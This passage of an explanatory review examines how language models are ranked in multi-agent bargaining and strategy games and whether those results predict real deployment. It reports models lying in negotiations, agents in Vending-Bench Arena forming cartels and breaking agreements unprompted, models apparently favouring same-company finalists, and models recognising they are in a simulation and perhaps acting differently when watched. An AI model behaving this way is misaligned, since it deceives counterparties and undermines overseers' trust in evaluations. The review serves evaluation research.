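This is too small to explain why GPT-5.5 won 45 per cent of its games when an average player would win 14 per cent. It explains even less of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, which could benefit from the same jurors. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, in eighth place, is only 0.13 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, in tenth, and a few friendly votes could change their order.

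Murphy acknowledges that the finding casts doubt on the scoring. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that a player's skill is the same whoever else is playing, but in this game a finalist's chances depend on where its jurors come from.

One remedy is to admit only one model per company to each game. The 49 models come from twelve companies, so there are enough companies to fill seven seats. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 would then never meet, and researchers would have to compare them through their results against other models. Alternatively, researchers could leave out same-company votes and recount the finals. This would be easy because the logs include every vote, but it would correct only the last round. Models may also have spared others from their own company in the five elimination votes, but Murphy didn't test for this.

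### Who the opponents were

Murphy removed some models from the pool during the study because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable connections. Models that joined later therefore probably met stronger opponents. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks above Claude Opus 4.5 despite winning a slightly smaller share of its games.

Average payoffs have no such correction. Suppose two models bargain over 100 coins with a weak opponent and a strong one.

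| Model | Average against the weak opponent | Average against the strong opponent | Overall average | Average with opponents weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 coins in 90 games | 30 coins in 10 games | 57 | 45 |
| B | 65 coins in 50 games | 35 coins in 50 games | 50 | 50 |

Suppose models A and B both play a weak opponent and a strong one. B does better against each, but A has the higher overall average because it mostly played the weak one. The bargaining benchmark PACT avoids this problem with an *opponent-balanced score*, which gives each opponent the same weight. This score needs enough games against every opponent. If A played the strong opponent only ten times, those ten games would make up half of its score, even if their results were unusual.

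Even with equal weights, the choice of opponents affects the ranking. If a designer adds a second weak opponent that plays just like the first, weak play counts for two-thirds of the balanced score instead of half. Researchers could group similar models and weight the groups, or recompute the ranking with each opponent left out in turn. If removing one opponent reverses the order of two models, their ranking mostly reflects how each handles that opponent.

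#### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

No set of ratings can describe a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of their games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and C beats A in 70 per cent. If each pair plays equally often, all three models win half their games and get equal ratings. These ratings are fair as averages but predict individual matches poorly.

Now a fourth model joins, and it plays exactly like C. A now has two opponents that beat it, so it wins only 43 per cent of its games, while B wins 57 per cent. B appears to be the best model, although neither A nor B has changed. A company could exploit this by entering several versions of a model that beats its main rival.

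Researchers should publish the result of every pairing beside the ranking, so that readers can see any cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But an apparent cycle may be luck. If three models are equally good and one comes out ahead in each pair, the three results have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. Researchers should therefore run more games between the three before trying to explain it.

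In games with more than two players, comparing models in pairs isn't enough to rank them fairly. Model A may usually finish ahead of model B, except when model C is present and sides with B. To detect this, researchers would have to compare A's record against B in games with and without C.

### Seats and kingmakers

A player's position in the game can affect its payoff more than a large difference in skill. When copies of GPT-5.1 bargained with full information, whichever side made the only offer took nearly the whole surplus. If one model made the first offer more often, the ranking would mainly reflect that advantage.

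Murphy redraws the speaking order for the private talks and the pitches in each round. Over hundreds of games, this evens out the advantage of speaking early or late, but GPT-5.2 Pro's five games are too few for that. A designer with a small budget can instead rotate the players, so that seven models each sit in every seat once over seven games. If the players always rotate in the same direction, each model moves directly after the same rival in every game, so the designer should also change who sits next to whom.

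Kingmaking is harder to remove. Suppose North has 48 coins, East 47 and South 5 at the end of a winner-take-all game. South loses either way, but if it gives its coins to East, East wins with 52. North and East may have played equally well up to that point, but the ranking records a win for East and a loss for North because of South's gift.

Agent Island, like the Elimination Game, deliberately includes kingmaking through its jury vote, so winning over players who have lost is one of the skills it measures. In a game meant to measure bargaining or investment, the same kind of vote would be noise.

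A designer can reduce kingmaking by letting every player keep what it earns, because South then loses five coins if it gives them away. If the game must have a single winner, researchers could save the game when South can no longer win, then replay the end with several different models in South's seat. If East wins six of ten replays and North wins four, East gets 0.6 of a win and North gets 0.4. This divides the credit more fairly, but researchers have to run ten endings instead of one and decide when South could no longer win.

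### How much luck can do

If eight equally good players compete for one prize, as they might in the Buyout Game, each should win 12.5 per cent of games. In practice, their records will differ. For a true win rate *p* and *n* games, about 95 per cent of observed win rates lie within

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

| Games | Likely range for one of eight equal players |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% to 19.0% |
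| 400 | 9.3% to 15.7% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% to 14.5% |

After 100 games, one player could have three times as many wins as another without being any better. A ranking also draws attention to the extremes. If the same eight equally good players compete in all 100 games, the luckiest will typically rank first with about 18 wins and the unluckiest last with about 8.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Reducing it to one percentage point either way would take about 4,200 games for each player, which is expensive when every game has eight models exchanging messages.

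Researchers can save some of that cost by giving each model the same luck. In a card game such as Cattle Trade, they could replay one shuffled deck until each model has played each seat once. If the deck favours the third seat, every model then gets that advantage once. Bridge clubs similarly have every table play the same hands.

Counting every auction or message as a separate result would overstate the evidence. A model that makes an enemy in the second round may suffer for it in every later round, so a game with 200 moves is closer to one observation than to 200. Murphy accounts for this in the voting analysis by treating votes within a game as related.

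### Choosing a model as a move

A different approach is to ask which model a person should send to bargain, given the models that other people might send. Smithline and colleagues studied this choice in 2025 with nine language-model variants, strategies learned by trial and error, and simple fixed rules. The players divided a set of items that each player valued differently. Smithline and colleagues treated each model as a possible move in an *empirical meta-game*, with payoffs taken from simulated matches. They looked for equilibria, in which nobody could gain by sending a different model.

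In this invented example, three strategies are used to divide 100 coins. Hard insists on 70, Even insists on 50, and Soft accepts whatever the other leaves, up to 50. Each entry is the payoff of the strategy on the left.

| Strategy | Against Hard | Against Even | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Even | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Soft | 30 | 50 | 50 |

In one equilibrium, 40 per cent of people send Hard and 60 per cent send Soft. Hard and Soft then each earn 42 coins on average, and Even would earn 30. The *regret* of a strategy is how much a person loses by using it instead of the best available one, so Even has a regret of 12 coins, and Hard and Soft have none.

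Unlike an average over all opponents, regret gives most weight to the opponents that people would have reason to choose. Adding a strategy that nobody would use doesn't change regret. But a meta-game can have more than one equilibrium. If everybody sends Even, nobody gains by switching, and in that equilibrium Even has no regret while Hard has a regret of 50. The same payoffs can therefore produce opposite rankings of Hard and Even, so anyone who ranks models by regret should state which equilibrium they used.

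*Exploitability* measures how badly a strategy does against an opponent chosen to beat it. The best reply to Soft is Hard, which leaves Soft with 30 coins. The best reply to Even leaves Even with 50, and the best reply to Hard is Soft, which leaves Hard with 70. Hard is therefore the least exploitable of the three, but two Hard players who meet would each get nothing. For this reason, researchers should report exploitability together with *welfare*, the players' combined payoff.

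Smithline and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and offered the best balance of welfare and fairness. They measured fairness partly by envy, meaning whether a player would have preferred the other's items to its own. Both models are old, so the result is now of historical interest.

The rigid Tough strategy is still useful because it exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that might not have appeared if language models had played only one another. A pool of polite models may never test whether a model can handle a player that refuses to concede. However, a test can reveal only the weaknesses its strategies attack, so measured exploitability is a minimum, and a cleverer opponent might take more.

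Smithline and colleagues estimated how uncertain the results were by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the analysis on many samples drawn at random from the games already played. Each sample can include some games more than once and leave others out. If a model has the lowest regret in only 60 per cent of the samples, its first place is uncertain. They also tested prompts with different amounts of strategic advice and found that more advice reduced obvious mistakes, so the ranking depends partly on how well the instructions prepare each model.

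### Opponents of known type

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the scaling study) avoids the problem of changing opponents by having every model bargain with the same programs. The model acts as buyer or seller of a single item. Each program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, and it is more likely to accept when the price is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but does not affect them.

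The programs come from six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the model's offers, how much their messages give away, and how noisy or aggressive they are. Each model plays 1,800 games. In a third of them, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal. Every model gets the same hidden prices and random draws, plays buyer as often as seller, and moves first as often as second. This removes differences in opponents, roles and turn order, and much of the luck.

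The table shows some results for 13 language models and three programs that concede at a fixed rate. The second column gives the average share of the surplus over all games in which a deal was possible, counting failures to agree as zero. It equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals.

| Player | Share of surplus | Agreement when a deal was possible | Share in completed deals | Games with a serious rule violation |
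|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.00% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.06% |
| Program conceding 30% each time | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.00% |

GPT-5.5, the clear winner of Agent Island, came seventh in *TERMS-Bench*, but only one percentage point ahead of the model in tenth place. The margins are about 1.5 points either way, so the models in seventh to tenth place are practically tied. The order also depends on the measure. Doubao had the highest agreement rate of any language model but was second to last by surplus, while GLM-5.1 got the most from completed deals but sometimes broke the rules. The *TERMS-Bench* website therefore gives no overall score.

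Because the researchers know the program's hidden type, they can also find out why a model falls short, which a ranking of wins would not show. They calculated a near-optimal way to play these programs and compared it with each model under three conditions: with only the prices and messages, with the correct probabilities for the program's type, and with the type itself. GPT-4o-mini still had 98 per cent of its shortfall when it knew the type, so its problem was acting on information. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct probabilities removed 1 per cent of the shortfall, and knowing the type removed the rest.

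Unexpectedly, all 13 models took a smaller share from programs whose messages hinted at their stance than from similar programs whose messages did not. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was clearly different from zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led models to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly.

A ranking against fixed programs is fair because every model takes the same test, but the test is narrow. The program responds only to prices, so being persuasive doesn't help a model. The program also can't learn a model's habits over many games or join a third player against it. Designers could extend the method to coalitions by filling six of Agent Island's seven seats with fixed programs and giving the seventh to each language model in turn. Every model would then face the same allies, rivals and jurors. The programs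 would need rules for whom to trust and when to turn on a partner, and a model's rank would depend on how realistic those rules were.

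## Do the results carry over to other games, instructions and real use?

Models that do well in one set of two-player games also tend to do well in others, which is fairly encouraging evidence that skill carries over. How a model treats the other players seems to depend much more on the game and the instructions. It is still unclear how well a model's skill or its treatment of other players in tests like Agent Island and *TERMS-Bench* predicts what it will do in a real job, such as negotiating contracts.

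### Fifty generated games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new card games, so that no model can have memorised the solutions. The program combines betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at hidden cards. From 12,351 candidates, the researchers kept 2,000 that were not too long and did not favour one seat too heavily, then chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

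In one of these games, two players each start with ten chips and three cards from a pack of eight. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of losing a chip. Habits from poker can mislead a player, because a king is worth 13 points but carries a penalty of three, so it counts no more than a ten.

All 50 games have two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. They allow no voluntary transfers or coalitions, so they test only competitive skill.

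Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. The models played every deal twice, swapping seats, and kept no memory of earlier deals. Shadarevian and colleagues told them to win as many chips as they could on average. The researchers then gave each model a strength, α, chosen so that when models *i* and *j* meet,

average of (chips *i* gains − chips *j* gains) = αᵢ − αⱼ.

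The twelve strengths add up to zero, so a positive α means that a model is better than the average of the twelve.

#### Capability profiles

Two models with the same α may win in different kinds of game. To find out whether they do, Shadarevian and colleagues used simple programs to simulate play and scored every game on five scales.

- State space is the number of different situations a player can meet.
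- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between moves depends on unseen cards and later play.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- Information is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- Precision is the cost of choosing a move slightly different from the best one.

A model's *capability profile* consists of five slopes, one for each scale. Each slope shows how much the model's strength changes when a game scores one standard deviation higher on that scale and the same on the other four. The table gives two of the slopes and a measure called local jaggedness.

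| Model | Strength (α) | Slope for temporal contingency | Slope for information | Local jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.37 | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.37 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.14 | +0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.23 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.13 | +0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.32 | +0.07 | 0.17 |
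| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −0.63 | −0.27 | 0.35 |

In an average game, GPT-5.4 should beat Qwen 3.5 by about 1.2 chips. In a game one standard deviation higher on temporal contingency, the predicted gap is about 1.9 chips. Simple games may therefore make models look more alike than they are. Only 11 of the 60 slopes differed clearly from zero, so most of the finer differences between profiles could be noise. Six of those 11 slopes were for temporal contingency.

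#### How abruptly results change

A model's profile helps predict how well it will play a new game only if the model plays similar games about equally well. Suppose models A and B play four games, each slightly more complex than the last.

| Model | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The averages are equal, but only A's result in a fifth game would be easy to guess. *Local jaggedness* measures this difference. For each game, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted a model's strength from the other 49 games, assuming that it varies smoothly along the five scales. They then compared the prediction with the actual result. Luck also causes some of the misses, so they subtracted its share:

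jaggedness = √(variance of the misses − variance expected from luck).

If the misses have a standard deviation of 0.25 and luck alone would produce 0.20, jaggedness is √(0.0625 − 0.04) = 0.15. These figures are in units of the spread of payoffs in a game when both players move at random.

Llama 3.3 70B is clearly the most erratic of the twelve models, followed by Qwen 3.5. The method can't resolve differences below about 0.1, so it doesn't separate the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1's zero is especially uncertain, because that model played against only one opponent in most games.

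GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall but did worse than average in a three-card game. It sometimes bluffed, as game theory recommends, but Llama 3.3 70B called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 played as if an opponent who bet held the best card, which was nearly always true of these opponents. Astra's poor result in this one game could be luck, but its bluffs show that theoretically sound play can lose to a weak opponent. A model's strong results against one set of opponents may therefore not carry over to another.

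### From card games to negotiation

Shadarevian and colleagues tested the ranking on games that were not used to produce it. They compared rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| New games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten more betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| A board game | 0.79 |
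| A market with repeated competition | 0.78 |
| A negotiation over four issues | 0.82 |
| Six new games combined, including the three above | 0.95 |

General ability doesn't fully explain this agreement. The LMArena ranking had a correlation of only 0.72 with the results in the six new games, and the 50-game ranking still predicted those results well with the LMArena ranking held constant.

A ranking from one game is less reliable than one from many games. Rankings from each of the six new games correlated with the 50-game ranking at between 0.66 and 0.88. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten models in the board game but sixth to eighth in three card games. Rankings from five of the 50 games usually agreed well with the full ranking, but in one selection in twenty the correlation was 0.68 or lower. Cattle Trade and Agent Island are single games, so their rankings deserve similar caution.

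The models' ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked models by wins instead of chips, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the old one. The rankings differed because some models won often but by small amounts.

The negotiation is closest to the games in which players can create value. Stronger models earned more for themselves in it, but the correlation between a model's rank and the value it helped create was only 0.54, which could be chance with ten models. The five weaker models also accepted nearly all the deals that were worse than walking away. These results fit the earlier evidence that weak models lose much of their value through mistakes, but give little support to the idea that a strong model makes its partner better off.

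### Does conduct carry over as well as skill?

A ranking by chips won doesn't show whether a model cooperates or tells the truth. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. The developers' models had become alike in competitive play, but their tendency to cooperate differed by a factor of 48. If that figure compares rates of cooperation, at least one model cooperated about 2 per cent of the time or less. Cooperation also changed between generations of models, so a developer's older model is a poor guide to how its newest one will behave.

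The same model can be more honest in one game than in another. In PieArena's business-school cases, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 50 per cent in haggling over a single price. For o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, the rate rose from 6 to 47 per cent. The researchers suggest that haggling leaves more room for claims nobody can check, such as having a better offer from someone else. The exact rates depend on the judge model, but a test based on job offers would have missed much of this behaviour.

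### The same negotiation with different instructions

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) changed the players' instructions and kept the rest of the game almost the same. Six parties negotiate five issues in a project such as an airport, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 turns, the company behind the project proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the company and the party that provides the budget, reach their minimum. Only about 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

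The researchers told *compromising* players to aim for a balanced deal, and *greedy* players to maximise their own score while still seeking agreement. They told an *adversarial* player to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another party, which they either named or let the player choose. The game has no transfers or takeovers, but a saboteur can build a coalition against its target.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with other models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a successful deal. The GPT-4 results come from the original work.

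| Instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Adversarial player choosing its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Adversarial player with a given target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

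With GPT-4, every change made agreement less likely. The greedy player could end up with more at the others' expense, and the party a saboteur was told to target got less. The scoring may explain part of the drop in agreement with a saboteur, because a deal then had to satisfy all five other parties. Normally, a deal could leave any one party without a veto below its minimum.

#### Which claims held?

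Carrasco Pollo and colleagues checked three claims. They confirmed that models behave greedily or destructively when told to, and that this harms the group, but their results give weaker support for the harm to the group. Greedy players again kept higher scores and targets again did worse, yet GPT-4o mini reached more deals in four of the six altered versions. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so a deal rate of 55 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 55 to 95 per cent.

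The claim that the games are varied and easy to adjust was only partly confirmed. Changing the minimum scores or the number of players made agreement easier or harder. But all five original games, and all ten new ones that the researchers generated with the original instructions, were about construction projects. Removing words such as "project" from those instructions produced games about other subjects, including a conference and a military budget.

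Carrasco Pollo and colleagues rejected the claim that the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models, because the order changed from game to game.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small beats GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game but loses by 55 in game 3, so testing only one of the two games would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

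#### Why some comparisons were unfair

The private notes that models write before they speak also affect how the models compare. The original instructions could ask a model to calculate its score for earlier deals, guess what others want, list possible deals, choose one and plan ahead. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded in 15 per cent of games with all five steps, and in 81 per cent when the instructions left out the calculation and the list. GPT-3.5 did best with all five, at 20 per cent. The researchers then tested the other models with the version that suited GPT-4.

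When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 versions of the steps, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80 to 95. Qwen did better with every version, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points. A fairer comparison would give every model the same instructions and also report each model's best result.

The software also distorted some scores. If a model left out the tags around its public answer, the program published its private notes, and the benchmark counted this as leaking a secret. Smaller models often made this formatting error, so they appeared to be bad at keeping secrets. The code also sometimes counted an earlier proposal as the final deal, which raised success rates.

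A simple program showed that agreement doesn't require persuasion. Each party in turn changed the proposed deal, taking the issues in random order, until the deal met that party's minimum. In game 1, this produced a unanimous deal 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4.

### Changing the story or the reasoning budget

Changing the wording of a game can affect how often models cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) reanalysed four games in which models chose between cooperating and looking after themselves. The cooperation rate was 31 percentage points higher when the story was about sharing with a friend than when it was about business. The data come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the size of the effect may be different for newer models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review that also relies on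 older models, concludes that extra information in the instructions easily sways them.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios pushed models towards self-interest. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with no story, the models chose the equilibrium, in which both players defect, 91 per cent of the time on average. Numbers make the selfish choice easier to calculate, but they also show that the scenario is a game.

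Some models play much the same way when a game is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. The researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to hold back. They ran the new version only once, so this is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

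*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) argues that a measured rate of cooperation could reflect the scale of the payoffs rather than a stable property of the model. Designers can check this by multiplying every coin amount in a game by ten. If East then betrays South more often, East is responding to the size of the numbers, because the incentives haven't changed.

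More reasoning seems to help a little in competitive games. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four models, with the same deals and opponents. The gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.53 chips a game. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was clearly above zero, and that result was based on just three games. Earlier bargaining studies found no reliable benefit.

Information about an opponent had a larger effect. Models gained 0.72 more chips a game when the instructions included the complete strategy of a programmed opponent. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without this information and 1.02 with it, which is within the margin of error of perfect play. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both times. A capable model may therefore fully exploit a weakness only after being told what it is.

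### Does betrayal show more than obedience?

If a researcher tells a model to win So Long Sucker and it betrays its last ally, it has followed its instructions, because the rules require every winner to do this. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, and a model that betrays an ally in this game may likewise be trustworthy elsewhere. This objection is even stronger for the saboteur that Abdelnabi and colleagues created, because they instructed it to isolate another party. GPT-4 was able to do this, but the result doesn't show that it would have done so unprompted.

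But companies also give the agents they deploy goals to maximise. A shop owner may ask an agent to increase profits without saying how it should treat suppliers. The models in Vending-Bench Arena had a similar goal, and nobody told them to form cartels or break agreements. If a model lies to a simulated supplier because lying raises profits, we have some reason to expect it to lie to a real one.

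This reply is convincing for games that set a goal and let the player choose how to reach it. It is less convincing when betrayal is the point of the game or when no honest move could have won. Real instructions may also include limits that the game left out, such as a company's rule against misleading customers.

Researchers could measure how much the instructions matter by running the same game with three versions: finish first, earn as much as possible, or earn as much as possible while keeping every promise. If East breaks its promise to South only when told to finish first, the betrayal probably reflects how East interpreted the contest. If East still breaks it when told to keep every promise, the betrayal can't be explained as following instructions.

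Finding that instructions control the behaviour would be only partly reassuring, because a careful employer could then prevent betrayals, but a careless or dishonest one could cause them.

#### Models that know they are playing

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a simulation, as the models in Vending-Bench did. It might betray more freely because no real person can lose money, or be more honest because it expects somebody to read the log. So its behaviour in real use could be better or worse than in the game.

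The effect of explicit payoffs in *GT-HarmBench* suggests that models may act more selfishly in an obvious game than they would in real use, although explicit payoffs also make the arithmetic easier, which could explain the effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model the same payoffs in a table labelled as a game and in an ordinary company spreadsheet. They could also ask the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was real, then compare its behaviour when it answered yes and when it answered no. Its answer might be wrong or dishonest, so comparing the table with the spreadsheet would give better evidence.

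### What business-school cases add

Realistic cases make the game less obvious and let researchers compare models with people who have practised the same task. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. They negotiated the price of a property in one case and a job offer with seven issues in the other. The table covers completed deals, chosen so that each side spoke first equally often.

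| Case | Students' role | Deals | GPT-5's share of the surplus | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property price | Always the seller | 68 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Job offer | Recruiter or candidate | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 clearly got more than the students in the property case. But it was always the buyer, and no two students played this case against each other, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. In the job case, the students had a small lead, which could be due to chance. They had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had help from a structured planning procedure. The results support the claim that GPT-5 can compete with trained students, but 40 deals are too few to show that they are equally good.

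In a third case, students played each other and each model played a copy of itself. Student pairs scored 0.87 on a normalised measure of the total surplus, while two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.96. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 without the planning procedure, significantly below the students, and 0.90 with it. Whether that model seems worse than people at creating value therefore depends on whether it uses the planning procedure.

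The cases also showed practical failures that might not appear in a simple game. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final contract only 68 per cent of the time. The invalid contracts often had correct terms with an added explanation, which a person would understand but software that carries out deals automatically might reject.

These negotiations were still exercises. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring assumes people can put a number on everything they want and add the numbers up. A real client may not know how many days of holiday they would give up for a higher salary. Each case ended after one deal, so a good reputation brought no later business. In matches between models, a reputation score 0.1 higher than the opponent's was associated with a share of the surplus about 2.3 percentage points smaller. A company that deals with the same supplier every year might accept a smaller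 share to keep a good reputation.

### Comparing games with deployment

No published study seems to compare a model's behaviour in one of these games with the same model's behaviour in deployment. Anthropic's Project Deal comes close to real use because its models traded actual belongings, but it didn't test whether behaviour in a game predicted how honest or cooperative each model would be.

Researchers could make that comparison with purchasing agents. They would first measure how often each of ten models keeps its promises in a game, at several levels of temptation. They would then give the same models real but limited budgets and record how often each one honours the terms it offers to suppliers. A person would approve every payment. The suppliers would have to agree to take part and should not know which model they are dealing with.

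If the game is useful for choosing an agent, the models that keep their promises in it should also keep them with suppliers. With ten models, the rank correlation between promise-keeping in the two settings would have to be about 0.65 or higher to make chance an unlikely explanation. Researchers would also need to use the same instructions in both settings, because different wording could hide a real connection or create a false one.
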